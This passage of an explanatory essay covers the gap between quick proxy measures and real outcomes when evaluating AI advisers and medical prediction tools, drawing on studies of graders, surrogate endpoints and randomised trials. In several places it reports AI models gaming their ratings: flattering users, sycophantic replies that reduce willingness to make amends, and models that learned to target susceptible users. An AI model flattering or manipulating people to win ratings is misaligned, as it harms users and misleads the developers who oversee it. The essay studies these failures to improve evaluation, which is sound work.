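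A more capable grader doesn't necessarily solve this. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models led by Jinming Yang, in which greater capability didn't reduce a model's preference for its own output and sometimes increased it. Choosing a gold judge from a different company, as in the rubric experiment, removes the most direct form of this bias. But models from different companies may still all favor long or confident answers, so some human grading is still needed.

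Benchmarks can mislead in a similar way. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 roughly tie on Epoch's index of many benchmarks, but Hong found a 17-point difference between them when people graded their work by hand.

Evaluators should therefore check the grader against people before relying on it, and a high rate of agreement isn't enough. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) gives an example that applies equally to advice. Suppose an expert and an AI grader both pass 85 of 100 answers, both fail 5, and disagree about the other 10, with each passing 5 that the other fails. They agree 90% of the time, but because each passes 90 answers, they would agree 82% of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, where 1 is perfect. More worryingly, the grader passed half of the ten answers that the expert failed.

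A random sample also contains few bad answers. If 2% of answers are seriously wrong, a sample of 100 will contain about two, and each one the grader misses lowers its measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. A better sample has, say, 40 routine answers, 40 borderline ones and 40 bad ones, with the results weighted by how often each kind occurs in practice.

Finally, choosing a model by its gold score turns that score into a target. Yang and colleagues measured it about 30 times over 600 steps. If the true score had stayed constant and each measurement had contained independent random error with a standard deviation of one point, the highest measurement would have been about two points too high on average. Error of that size could explain much of the three-point decline in the medical score, but not the fall in science. The medical score also declined at both smaller model sizes, so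 chance is a less likely explanation.

### A procedure for evaluators

For an adviser that answers questions like the nurse's, an evaluator could proceed as follows.

1. **Choose the gold measure before training.** It should share as little as possible with the proxy, including the model that does the grading and any features it counts. Experts with access to the clinic's accounts would be better than another model that reads only the answer. Score accuracy, missing answers, flattery and length separately, because good results on other measures can hide flattery, as they did with OpenAI's GPT-4o update.

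2. **Test the gold measure.** Have experts grade a sample that contains plenty of bad answers, and report how many of those the AI grader misses. Include pairs in which a polished answer is wrong and a plain one is right. If the grader prefers the polished answers, correct it or use people instead.

3. **Write questions that separate approval from benefit.** Include unwelcome facts, conflicts between a goal and a preference, and users who argue back for several rounds. Add cases that resemble the training conversations, since the models that Williams and colleagues trained behaved well on standard tests. Report vulnerable users separately so that the average can't hide harm to them.

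4. **Raise the pressure beyond the level planned for release.** Save the model at regular intervals during training, or increase N step by step. Record the proxy, the gold scores and the KL divergence each time. If the gold score is still rising at the planned level, the extra steps show how much margin there is.

5. **Use the same questions at every step.** Suppose a later version loses 60 correct answers out of 500 and gains 35. That is a fall of five percentage points, with a standard error of about two. Treating the two sets of results as unrelated would raise the standard error to about three, and the fall could pass for chance.

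6. **Read the answers around the point where the curves part.** Look for what the proxy has started to reward, such as empty headings or made-up detail. Check for faults in the test as well, including length limits that cut off the answer.

7. **Choose a version from before the decline and test it again.** Use new questions and, if possible, a different grader or human experts, because the score that led to the choice is probably too high. Where fine-tuning is possible, run the contrastive-belief test on this version and an earlier one.

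8. **Apply a release rule that was in place before the results.** For instance, the developer could agree not to release an update if its gold score is more than two percentage points below the current version's, or if it gives more harmful advice to any group of users, however much people like it. If the result is too uncertain to tell, collect more gold judgments before training any further on the proxy.

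## Testing whether a quick measure can stand in for a slow outcome

Even a good gold measure usually measures the quality of an adviser's answers rather than the outcomes that matter, which may take years to appear. Developers of predictive tools can train on records of what happened to earlier people, but those records often contain only a convenient substitute for the outcome of interest. A tool can predict the substitute accurately and still lead to poor decisions.

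### Cost in place of need

American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments, and many use commercial algorithms to choose the patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used of these algorithms at a large academic hospital. The algorithm calculated a risk score from a patient's insurance claims for the previous year, without using race. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. The score was meant to reflect need, but the algorithm was trained to predict the patient's total medical cost in the coming year.

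The researchers compared the scores of 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 White patients with their health records from 2013 to 2015. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, later care cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients.

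Both results are possible because Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers such as transport and childcare, and to discrimination and mistrust within the health system, as possible reasons. To estimate the effect on the programme, they simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally healthy at the threshold. In the simulation, the share of Black patients among those automatically identified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

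They then trained three new models on the same kind of data, changing only the label. For each model, they looked at the patients at or above the 97th percentile of predicted risk.

| Training label | Share of all costs in this group | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in this group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
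| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

A developer who selected a model for its ability to find expensive patients would have chosen the one that was worst at finding sick patients. Doctors corrected little of this. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. The figure would have been 18.3% if the hospital had enrolled patients at random from each band of scores, and 26.9% if it had enrolled those with the most predicted chronic conditions in each band.

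The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients across the country. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the manufacturer and the researchers changed only the label, replacing it with an index of health and cost, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758.

*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* stresses that the original findings concern one algorithm at one medical centre. The national data largely resolve the concern about relying on a single centre, but they don't show how common the problem is in other algorithms. Researchers have since published checklists for finding such bias, including *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application*, which covers whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. However,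 *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* reports that there is still no agreed quantitative method for routinely checking models in use.

Need is also only a substitute for benefit. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that health systems assume the patients with the greatest needs will gain most from the programme. But another nurse may do little for a patient with six conditions and well-organised care, and may keep a patient with four conditions who keeps missing insulin doses out of hospital. Records of past illness don't show this difference, because it depends on what would happen to each patient with and without the programme.

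### Accurate predictions that cause harm

A better label can still lead to worse decisions once people act on the predictions. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hospital that wants to give less palliative radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer because of the side effects. The hospital builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing, and then treats only the patients with a good predicted chance of surviving that long. Fast-growing tumours shorten life, but they also respond better to radiotherapy. The hospital therefore stops treating the patients who would benefit and continues treating those who wouldn't.

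Suppose there are 100 patients with each kind of tumour, and the hospital used to give them all radiotherapy. Of those with slow-growing tumours, 60 survive six months with or without it. Of those with fast-growing tumours, 40 survive with it and 20 without it. Once the hospital follows the model and stops giving radiotherapy to patients with fast-growing tumours, 20 more patients die within six months.

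A common measure of a model's accuracy is the area under the curve (AUC). Here, it is the probability that a randomly chosen survivor had a higher predicted chance of survival than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. The AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because withholding treatment has widened the survival gap that the model predicted.

A helpful model can have the opposite result. Suppose 100 people each have a 30% risk of a heart attack and another 100 each have a 10% risk, and doctors start giving the high-risk group a drug that halves their risk.

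| Example | Outcome before | Outcome after | AUC before | AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiotherapy for patients with good predictions | 100 survivors | 80 survivors | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Preventive drug for people at high risk | 40 heart attacks | 25 heart attacks | 0.66 | 0.56 |

A hospital that judged both models by their AUC would keep the harmful one and might withdraw the helpful one.

Another common check is calibration, which requires that about 40% of the patients given a 40% chance of survival do survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated on past data stays calibrated after deployment only if treatment decisions don't change, or change only where treatment makes no difference. Good calibration both before and after deployment is therefore a sign that the model had no effect on outcomes. In the radiotherapy example, the model would still predict 40% survival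 for patients with fast-growing tumours when only 20% of them survived. That would show that something had changed, although in a real hospital the cause might be sicker patients or a new drug rather than the model.

The proofs cover a simple setting, where the model adds one yes-or-no feature and doctors previously treated either everyone or no one. But the harmful cases don't depend on unusual treatments. In simulations limited to treatments that help on average, some harmful models still gained more than 0.1 in AUC.

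*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes how such an error could persist. In its hypothetical example, a hospital denies a form of life support to groups whose predicted survival is below 10%, including people who have had stem-cell transplants. Their survival then worsens because they no longer receive the treatment. If the treatment improves enough to help them, nobody finds out, because the hospital has no new cases to learn from.

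Advice can create the same loop. If an assistant tells the nurse that she has almost no chance of getting a specialist post, she may not apply, which would make the prediction come true. A developer who checked only the prediction's accuracy would count it as a success.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend testing a model's effect with a cluster-randomised trial, in which some caregivers, chosen at random, can use the model and others can't. Comparing the average outcomes of the two groups' patients shows whether access helped. Such trials take as long as the outcome takes to appear, so researchers look for quicker measures that can predict the result.

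### Prentice's criterion

A surrogate is a quick measure that researchers use to predict the effect of a change on a slower outcome. In cancer trials, for example, they may use tumour size in place of survival. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, proposed a strict condition for using the word: a test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. Researchers usually express the main requirement as

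P(outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(outcome | surrogate)

Under this condition, once we know a patient's surrogate measurement, knowing their treatment does not help us predict their outcome any better. For example, two patients whose tumours have shrunk to the same size must have the same chance of survival, whichever drug they took. If one of the drugs also damages the heart, the condition fails, even though patients with smaller tumours still tend to live longer on either drug.

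Molenberghs and colleagues (2002) point out that the criteria are hard to verify. A direct check requires a trial that has recorded the treatment, the surrogate and the true outcome, and by then researchers no longer need the surrogate for that treatment. To use it for the next treatment, they have to assume that the relationship between the surrogate and the outcome still holds. Even a surrogate that meets the criteria may not produce the benefit. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* warns that the statistical criteria don't account for common causes of the surrogate and the outcome.

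### The heart-rhythm drugs

The best-known failure of a surrogate comes from the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST). People who have extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, and drugs could suppress those beats. The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) explains that nobody knew whether suppressing them reduced the risk of death.

The trial randomly assigned patients to a drug or a placebo. It included only those whose extra beats a drug could suppress, so the surrogate responded well to treatment. But after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide (8.3%) had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%), according to the medical digest Journal Watch. Deaths from abnormal heart rhythms, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, were 3.6 times as likely on the drugs, and the investigators stopped this part of the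 trial early.

Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* defines it as a case where a treatment improves the surrogate, a better surrogate goes with a better outcome, and the treatment nevertheless makes the outcome worse. The statistician Tyler VanderWeele proposed three questions for judging the risk, which *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* summarises. They apply to ratings of advice as well as to drugs:

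- **Could the treatment do harm without affecting the surrogate?** An adviser might earn high ratings with a friendly manner while recommending products that people can't afford.
- **Could something else explain why the surrogate and the outcome go together?** People with secure finances may rate advice more generously and also do better after changing jobs. Raising everyone's ratings wouldn't make their finances more secure.
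- **Could the treatment change the surrogate in people for whom it matters little?** Suppose 100 users ask about films and 100 about debts. An update wins 40 more top ratings from the first group and loses 20 from the second, so the total rises by 20. If each lost rating reflects a confusing repayment plan that costs someone £500, users are £10,000 worse off.

These questions rely on judgment, so researchers also look at evidence from past trials. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* explains that a surrogate can predict which patients will live longer without predicting which treatments will lengthen lives. Researchers therefore need to check whether treatments that improved the surrogate more also improved survival more. A developer could do the same with past updates to an adviser by comparing each update's effect on ratings with its effect on outcomes. This comparison requires several updates,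 because each one provides a single data point even if it reaches thousands of users.

A surrogate that fails for one treatment or group of patients may still work for another. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors extended the CAST result to several kinds of heart disease that the trial hadn't studied.

### Combining several quick measures

Economists have the same problem when they evaluate schools or job training, where the benefits may take decades to appear. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines several short-term measures into a single prediction of the long-term outcome. The method uses two datasets. One comes from an experiment and records who received the treatment and their short-term results, but not the final outcome. The other records short-term results and final outcomes for different people, but not who received the treatment.

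1. In the second dataset, estimate the average outcome for people with given short-term results and a given background. This estimate is the surrogate index.
2. Calculate the index for everyone in the experiment.
3. Subtract the average index of the untreated group from that of the treated group.

If the experiment assigned people at random, the result is

estimated effect = average index with treatment − average index without treatment

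This equals the true long-term effect under three assumptions:

- **Unconfoundedness.** Within the experiment, who receives the treatment has nothing to do with how well they would have done anyway, once we allow for their background. Random assignment ensures this.
- **Surrogacy.** Prentice's condition holds, so the treatment affects the outcome only in ways that the short-term measures capture.
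- **Comparability.** People with the same short-term results and background have the same outcomes, on average, in both datasets.

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme for welfare recipients in California, where researchers had followed participants for nine years. They treated the 5,445 people in Riverside as the experiment and set aside their long-term results. They built the index from 13,725 people in three other places. The programme had actually raised average employment in Riverside by 6.4 percentage points over the nine years.

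| Data used | Effect on employment so far | Nine-year effect predicted by the index |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| First 6 quarters | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| First 12 quarters | 10.8 points | 6.5 points |

The early effect on employment faded, so anyone who assumed it would last would have overestimated the benefit by more than 80% after six quarters. The index did much better because it included evidence from the other sites about how long early jobs tended to last. The test was demanding in one respect, since Riverside pushed people to take any job quickly while the other sites put more weight on training.

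In another respect, the test was easy because early employment is part of the nine-year average and a natural predictor of the rest, whereas a rating of the nurse's conversation has no such direct connection to her life a year later. The table also shows that an index based on one quarter missed most of the effect, so the choice of data matters a great deal. Without the long-term results, nobody could have known from these data that six quarters were enough. Athey and colleagues therefore suggest building a library of indices that have matched long-term results in several studies.

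Using several measures can also make a surrogate less misleading. Athey and colleagues give the example of an online advertisement. If past advertisements were informative, people who clicked on them were more likely to buy, so clicks look like a good surrogate for sales. But a deceptive advertisement can attract many clicks from people with no interest in the product. Adding the time people spend on the seller's website as a second measure reduces the error, because most of those uninterested people leave quickly. This works less well if the advertiser also optimises for time on the website, since it could find ways to keep uninterested people there.

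### When a five-star rating is worth less

Ratings of advice can fail in the same way as clicks. Suppose that users who give the old adviser five stars gain £100 on average over the following year, and the others gain £40. Half the users are in each group, so the average gain is £70. A developer tests a new adviser on a random group of users, and 80% of them give it five stars. If the old relationship holds, the average gain should be

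0.8 × £100 + 0.2 × £40 = £88

The surrogate therefore predicts an improvement of £18. But suppose that people who give the new adviser five stars gain only £50, while the others still gain £40. The true average is then

0.8 × £50 + 0.2 × £40 = £48

The update has made users £22 worse off on average.

Surrogacy is the main assumption that fails. Two users who both give five stars have different expected gains if they used different advisers, so the rating doesn't capture everything the update changed. Comparability can fail separately, for instance if a recession reduces the gain to £50 for everyone who gives five stars, whichever adviser they use.

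| Situation | Gain with five stars, old adviser | Gain with five stars, new adviser | True averages | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both assumptions hold | £100 | £100 | £70 to £88 | +£18 |
| Recession | £50 | £50 | £45 to £48 | +£3 |
| New adviser's high ratings are worth less | £100 | £50 | £70 to £48 | −£22 |

In the recession, the developer overestimates the benefit but is right to prefer the new adviser. When high ratings are worth less only for the new adviser, the developer chooses the worse adviser.

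Strictly, comparability fails in the last row too, because the earlier data contain no users of the new adviser. Athey and colleagues provide formulas that divide the error between the two assumptions. If half the people in the experiment use each adviser, about £31 of the £40 error comes from the failure of surrogacy and about £9 from the failure of comparability. Both parts arise because the update changed the relationship between a five-star rating and a user's gain.

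Optimising for ratings makes this change likely. Suppose that, out of every 100 users, 50 gave the old adviser five stars, all for good advice worth £100. Under the new adviser, 40 users receive such advice and another 40 receive worthless flattery, and all 80 give five stars. Their average gain is £50, as in the example. Training on ratings rewards both kinds of answer equally, so it will produce more flattery wherever flattery is the easier way to get five stars. This is the causal variant of Goodhart's law. The old data couldn't have revealed the problem, because none of the old adviser's five-star ratings came from flattery.

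An increase in ratings of this size doesn't rule out harm. With 80% of users giving five stars, the new adviser is better than the old one only if those users gain more than £77.50 on average, so a fall of less than a quarter in what a five-star rating is worth would cancel the benefit. If the average gain among users who give the same rating could differ by up to £c between the two advisers, the true effect could be anywhere from £18 − c to £18 + c. The developer can rule out harm only by showing that c is below 18. Athey and colleagues derive similar bounds, and prove that the data can't rule out any effect if there is no limit on outcomes or on how badly an assumption fails.

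A lower average gain among five-star users doesn't always mean that an update is harmful. Suppose the new adviser leaves the gains of the original 50 five-star users unchanged but raises those of another 30 users from £40 to £60, and these 30 now give five stars too. The average gain among five-star users falls from £100 to £85, but the overall average rises from £70 to £76. The update is worthwhile, even though the surrogate still overstates its benefit.

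Developers should therefore follow up a random sample of all users of both advisers, not only the satisfied ones. If individual gains have a standard deviation of £100, following 400 users of each adviser gives a standard error of about £7 for the difference in averages, which would usually be enough to detect a loss of £22. Because the experiment assigned users at random, the difference also shows how much real impact the update gained or lost.

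Developers who can't wait a year could add other early measures, such as whether people carried out the advice or reversed their decision within a month. They should set aside at least some of these measures and not use them to train the system or choose between versions. Otherwise the new measures could also stop predicting users' gains.

### Detecting more cancers and preventing later ones

In breast screening, a good result on a quick measure can leave the slower outcome uncertain. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to standard or AI-supported screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. In AI-supported screening, an AI system assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and marked suspicious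 areas for them.

The quick measure is how many cancers screening detects. The slow outcome is the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years. These cancers tend to be more aggressive, so reducing them is one of the main aims of screening.

| Measure | AI-supported screening | Standard screening |
|---|---|---|
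| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The AI-supported screening found more cancers without lowering specificity, the share of women without cancer who correctly receive a clear result. The increase in sensitivity was statistically significant (p = 0.031). Interval cancers were 12% less common, but this difference wasn't significant (p = 0.41; 95% confidence interval from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase).

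Sensitivity improved more clearly partly because of how it is calculated:

sensitivity = cancers detected at screening / (cancers detected at screening + interval cancers)

The published figures imply that screening detected about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it, which matches the 29% increase given in Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. If the AI group had had as many interval cancers as the group without AI (93), its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%. Most of the improvement in sensitivity therefore comes from the additional detections, and the rest from the fall in interval cancers.

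Detecting more cancers is valuable if it means finding dangerous ones early. But screening can also find cancers that would never have caused symptoms, which is known as overdiagnosis. Suppose a new system detected 100 more harmless cancers and left the number of interval cancers at 93. Sensitivity would rise from 73.8% to 79.6%, almost as much as in the trial, although no woman would be better off and some would have unnecessary treatment. Training a system only to maximise detections could produce this result.

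The trial doesn't show that this happened, but it does suggest that most of the 76 additional cancers wouldn't otherwise have appeared within two years. If all of them would have, interval cancers should have fallen from 93 to about 17, but even the most favourable end of the confidence interval corresponds to about 60. Some of the cancers that wouldn't have appeared in that time may be slow-growing and would have become dangerous later, and some may be harmless. Lund University describes the additional cancers as mostly small invasive ones that hadn't spread to the lymph nodes, which fits either explanation.

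Some of the interval cancer results are encouraging. The AI group had 75 invasive interval cancers, compared with 89 in the standard group, and 43 of the more aggressive subtypes, compared with 59. Gommers and colleagues present these results descriptively, and the numbers are small enough that chance could explain much of the differences.

The trial mainly tested whether AI-supported screening was acceptably close to standard screening, and it was. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase in interval cancers of no more than 20%, and the upper end of the confidence interval was an 18% increase. The AI also reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44%, so a health service short of radiologists has a good reason to adopt it even if interval cancers don't fall.

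The trial doesn't establish whether AI-supported screening saves lives, because interval cancers are a surrogate for deaths from breast cancer. Outside experts quoted by Science Media Centre Spain noted that the trial followed women for two years and didn't evaluate long-term outcomes. With longer follow-up, researchers could compare deaths and advanced cancers in the two groups. They could also check whether the standard group's total number of cancers eventually matches the AI group's, as it should if AI-supported screening mostly found the same cancers earlier.

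## Trials that record both users' opinions and their outcomes

The Swedish mammography trial could measure how AI support affected women because it assigned that support at random. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a difference in their outcomes estimates real impact. A trial of an AI adviser can use the same method and also ask people to rate the advice. This is the most direct test for divergence because the ratings and outcomes come from the same people over the same period.

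Suppose researchers randomly assign nurses who are thinking of changing jobs to three groups:

| Group | Average rating of the advice | Content with their job a year later |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | None | 50% |
| Old version of the adviser | 3.8 out of 5 | 58% |
| New version | 4.4 out of 5 | 52% |

The new version gets better ratings, but it raises the share of contented nurses by only 2 percentage points, compared with 8 for the old version. A trial comparing only the two versions would reveal this divergence but not whether the new version is better than no advice. A trial comparing only the new version with no advice would show a small benefit but not the divergence, because people who received no advice have nothing to rate.

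A trial therefore has to record:

- the outcomes of a group that doesn't receive the advice;
- whether people followed the advice;
- an immediate rating, before users know how their decision turned out;
- a later outcome, or a quick measure that researchers have good reason to accept as a surrogate for it.

If a trial finds no effect, knowing who followed the advice helps researchers tell whether people ignored it or followed it without benefit. The main comparison should still include everyone in each group, because nurses who act on advice may have more savings or determination than those who don't, and might have done better anyway.

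### How many people a trial needs

Let d be the difference between two groups' average outcomes, in standard deviations. With the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, an 80% chance of detecting the difference requires

people per group ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 16/d²

where 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and 0.84 from the 80% chance.

| Average effect (d) | People per group |
|---|---|
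| 0.5 | 64 |
| 0.3 | About 180 |
| 0.2 | 400 |
| 0.1 | 1,600 |
| 0.02 | 40,000 |

The last row could describe an adviser that lowers the well-being of 2% of users by a full standard deviation and leaves everyone else unchanged. In a trial with 1,000 people per group, the adviser would seriously harm about 20 people, but the trial would have only about a 7% chance of producing a significant result. A significant estimate would have to be at least 0.088 standard deviations, more than four times the true average effect, and about one in nine significant estimates would wrongly show a benefit. Small trials can therefore miss serious harm to a minority, like the susceptible users whom Williams and colleagues' models learned to target, and they tend to exaggerate the effects they detect.

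Researchers need fewer people if they also measure the outcome before people receive the advice. If the two measurements have a correlation of r, adjusting for the first one multiplies the required number of people by 1 − r². With a correlation of 0.8, a trial that would have needed 40,000 people needs 14,400. Testing many outcomes raises the number because it requires a stricter threshold for statistical significance. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) aimed for 380 people per group in *Tailored to you*, a five-day trial of relationship advice, to have a 90% chance of detecting an effect of 0.3.

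Large companies can run much bigger tests. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes a four-week test at Alibaba in which 5,940 customer service agents, only some of whom had an AI assistant, handled about 2.56 million chats. The number of chats overstates how much such a test can detect, because chats handled by the same agent tend to be alike. Customers rated only about 15% of the chats.

### Following advice without feeling better

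*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing advice like the nurse's. A representative sample of 2,302 people in the UK each talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Eight of the nine groups discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and the ninth chatted about hobbies. Across those eight, the researchers varied whether the model's instructions stressed safety, whether the instructions asked for concrete steps, and whether the model had personal details about the user. About 95% of participants returned two to three weeks later.

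By then, 75.6% of people in the advice groups said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% in the hobby group, where the chatbot had also made suggestions. More than 60% followed even high-stakes advice. But their well-being was no better than the hobby group's. Right after the conversation, the advice groups scored 0.09 lower on a combined measure of mood and mental health. At follow-up they scored 0.02 lower (95% interval from 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher).

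People who followed the advice rated it about one point higher on a five-point scale for making them feel better, and their well-being also improved more. People who followed suggestions about their hobbies reported the same benefits, so these results are not good evidence for personal advice in particular. Either following almost any advice helps a little, or people who follow advice were already more likely to improve.

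The trial doesn't clearly show divergence, because people didn't think the personal advice had helped them more than the hobby advice either. Giving the model personal details improved both perception and outcome. It raised the share of people who followed the advice from 73.6% to 77.7%, and well-being at follow-up was 0.05 higher than with impersonal advice. People who followed the personalised advice also felt slightly more benefit from it.

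The hobby chat may have helped people, so personal advice could still be better than no conversation at all. Three weeks is too short to judge a change of career. A filter also replaced potentially harmful messages that 22 participants would otherwise have seen.

The average also can't rule out harm to a few users. If the well-being score has a standard deviation of about one, as such scores usually do, severe harm to 2% of users would produce a difference of −0.02. Luettgau and colleagues therefore counted the people whose symptoms of depression or anxiety became clearly worse or crossed a clinical threshold, which was about 6% to 8% of every group. Counting them is a better way to detect rare harm because detecting a rise from 7% to 9% takes about 2,900 people per group, not 40,000. But the hobby group had only about 250 people if the nine groups were equal in size, so the trial could easily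 have missed such a rise.

Other trials suggest that the effect depends on what the AI system does. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a randomised trial of Flourish, a well-being app, among students at several institutions. Compared with the control group, students with the app showed slight improvements in loneliness, sense of belonging and positive mood. The analysis included students who hardly used the app, so selecting only keen users can't explain the benefit. But the effects on loneliness and belonging were tiny, and with p-values of 0.038 and 0.030, they could be due to chance.

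An outcome can also be hard to classify as good or bad. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) describes a trial in which people reflected on their careers either with a GPT-4o agent or in a journal. Those who talked to the agent ended up less committed to their career plans, which may be a benefit for someone with a bad plan.

### Flattering replies about a conflict

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of an adviser, which is closer to the choice developers face. In its live experiment, 800 people each recalled a real conflict with someone and discussed it with an AI model for eight turns. In half the conditions, the model was sycophantic and endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial systems do. In the other half, the model didn't flatter.

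On seven-point scales, people who talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves 1.03 points more in the right and were 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the model more and were more inclined to use it again. In a preprint of the paper, Cheng and colleagues report that these participants rated the model's answers 0.46 points higher for quality.

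Two further experiments, with 1,605 people, used written scenarios in which an online community had judged one person to be in the wrong. Participants imagined being that person and read one reply. Sycophantic replies reduced their willingness to make amends by 1.34 points in one experiment and 1.04 in the other. Telling people that the reply came from a human instead of an AI system made no significant difference.

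This is strong evidence that flattery can raise ratings while making people less willing to make amends, but weaker evidence of real harm. The researchers measured intentions just after the conversation and didn't find out who later apologised or whether any relationship suffered. The live experiment also relied on one person's account of each conflict, and some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. Without a group that received no advice, it is impossible to tell how much of the difference arose because the sycophantic model made people more stubborn and how much because the other model made them more conciliatory.

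A longer trial would also need to collect ratings more than once. Akbulut and colleagues had 992 people discuss relationships with an AI model on five consecutive days. Changes in how useful, competent and close the model seemed depended more on repeated use than on whether the model had personal information. A first-day rating may therefore be a poor guide to what regular users think.

### More confident and less accurate

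In some trials, researchers know the right answers and can compare people's confidence with their accuracy. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants, who were asked six hard questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their AI model nearly always got wrong.

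In the third experiment, some of the 812 participants could ask for AI advice and others couldn't. Some also earned 10 cents for each correct answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one.

| Condition | Average confidence | Correct answers | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no payment | 29.6 | 28% | 17% |
| AI available, no payment | 75.9 | 10% | 1% |
| No AI, payment | 37.7 | 33% | 21% |
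| AI available, payment | 73.5 | 17% | 2% |

If these percentages are shares of all questions, people playing for money lost an average of 1.3 cents per question without AI and 6.4 cents with it. Payment slightly reduced how often they asked for advice, from 5.4 times out of six to 4.9, and improved their accuracy, but barely lowered their confidence. In a later experiment, reminders of the payment before every question raised the share of declined questions from 2% to 8% when AI was available, still far below the 41% among people who had the same reminders but no AI. The pattern was similar when the advice appeared automatically.

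The experiments measure the effects of wrong advice but not how often advice is wrong. Marcoccia and colleagues found that newer models, including GPT-5.5, often answered most of these questions correctly. People who simply copied the advice would be more accurate than they were alone if the adviser was right more than about 28% of the time. But an adviser that was right 40% of the time could still leave them far too confident, which matters more when the decision is hard to reverse.

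### A trusted adviser and an unchanged donation

People can also rate an adviser highly without acting differently. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered participants in a lottery for £97, asked how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation, and promised to carry out the winner's decision. Before deciding, participants discussed the question with ChatGPT-5.5 or another participant, or received no advice.

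Participants rated the AI adviser much higher than the human one, by 0.92 standard deviations for trustworthiness and 0.89 for the quality of its advice. The AI also affirmed their plans in 87% of conversations, while human advisers did so in 47%. Yet the average donation was £25.80 with AI advice, £28.30 with human advice and £30.40 with no advice, and none of these differences in donations was statistically significant.

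The amounts that advisers suggested help to explain this. When they named a figure, the AI model's suggestions averaged £36.70 and the humans' averaged £35.90. When asked how to divide the prize without talking to a user, the same model gave all £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversation, it evidently adapted to what people already wanted. Its recommendations were much the same as the human advisers', but it gave more facts and reasons, which may have earned it the better ratings.

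AI advice may still affect donations. The published figures imply that, compared with no advice, it could have lowered them by up to about £10 or raised them by up to about £1. The trial had roughly 140 people per group, but detecting a true difference of £4.60 would take about 450 per group. The trial also tested an adviser with no instructions to influence the amount. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) instead had AI systems compete with professional canvassers to raise real money for charity.

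It is also unclear which donation would be best. Real impact includes effects on the people the charity protects from malaria as well as on the donor, and the trial could not weigh these effects against each other.

### Developers who thought they were faster

Programming tools do more than advise, but they allow an unusually clear comparison between what users believe and what is measured. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) covers 16 developers and 246 real tasks in projects the developers knew well. The developers listed the tasks and predicted how long each would take. The researchers then decided at random whether the developers could use AI on each one.

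For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, the developers' average forecast amounted to 76 minutes with it. Their estimate after the study amounted to 80 minutes, but the measured time was 119. The developers also reported the measured times themselves, but they recorded them task by task and usually filmed their screens, whereas they made only one overall estimate at the end.

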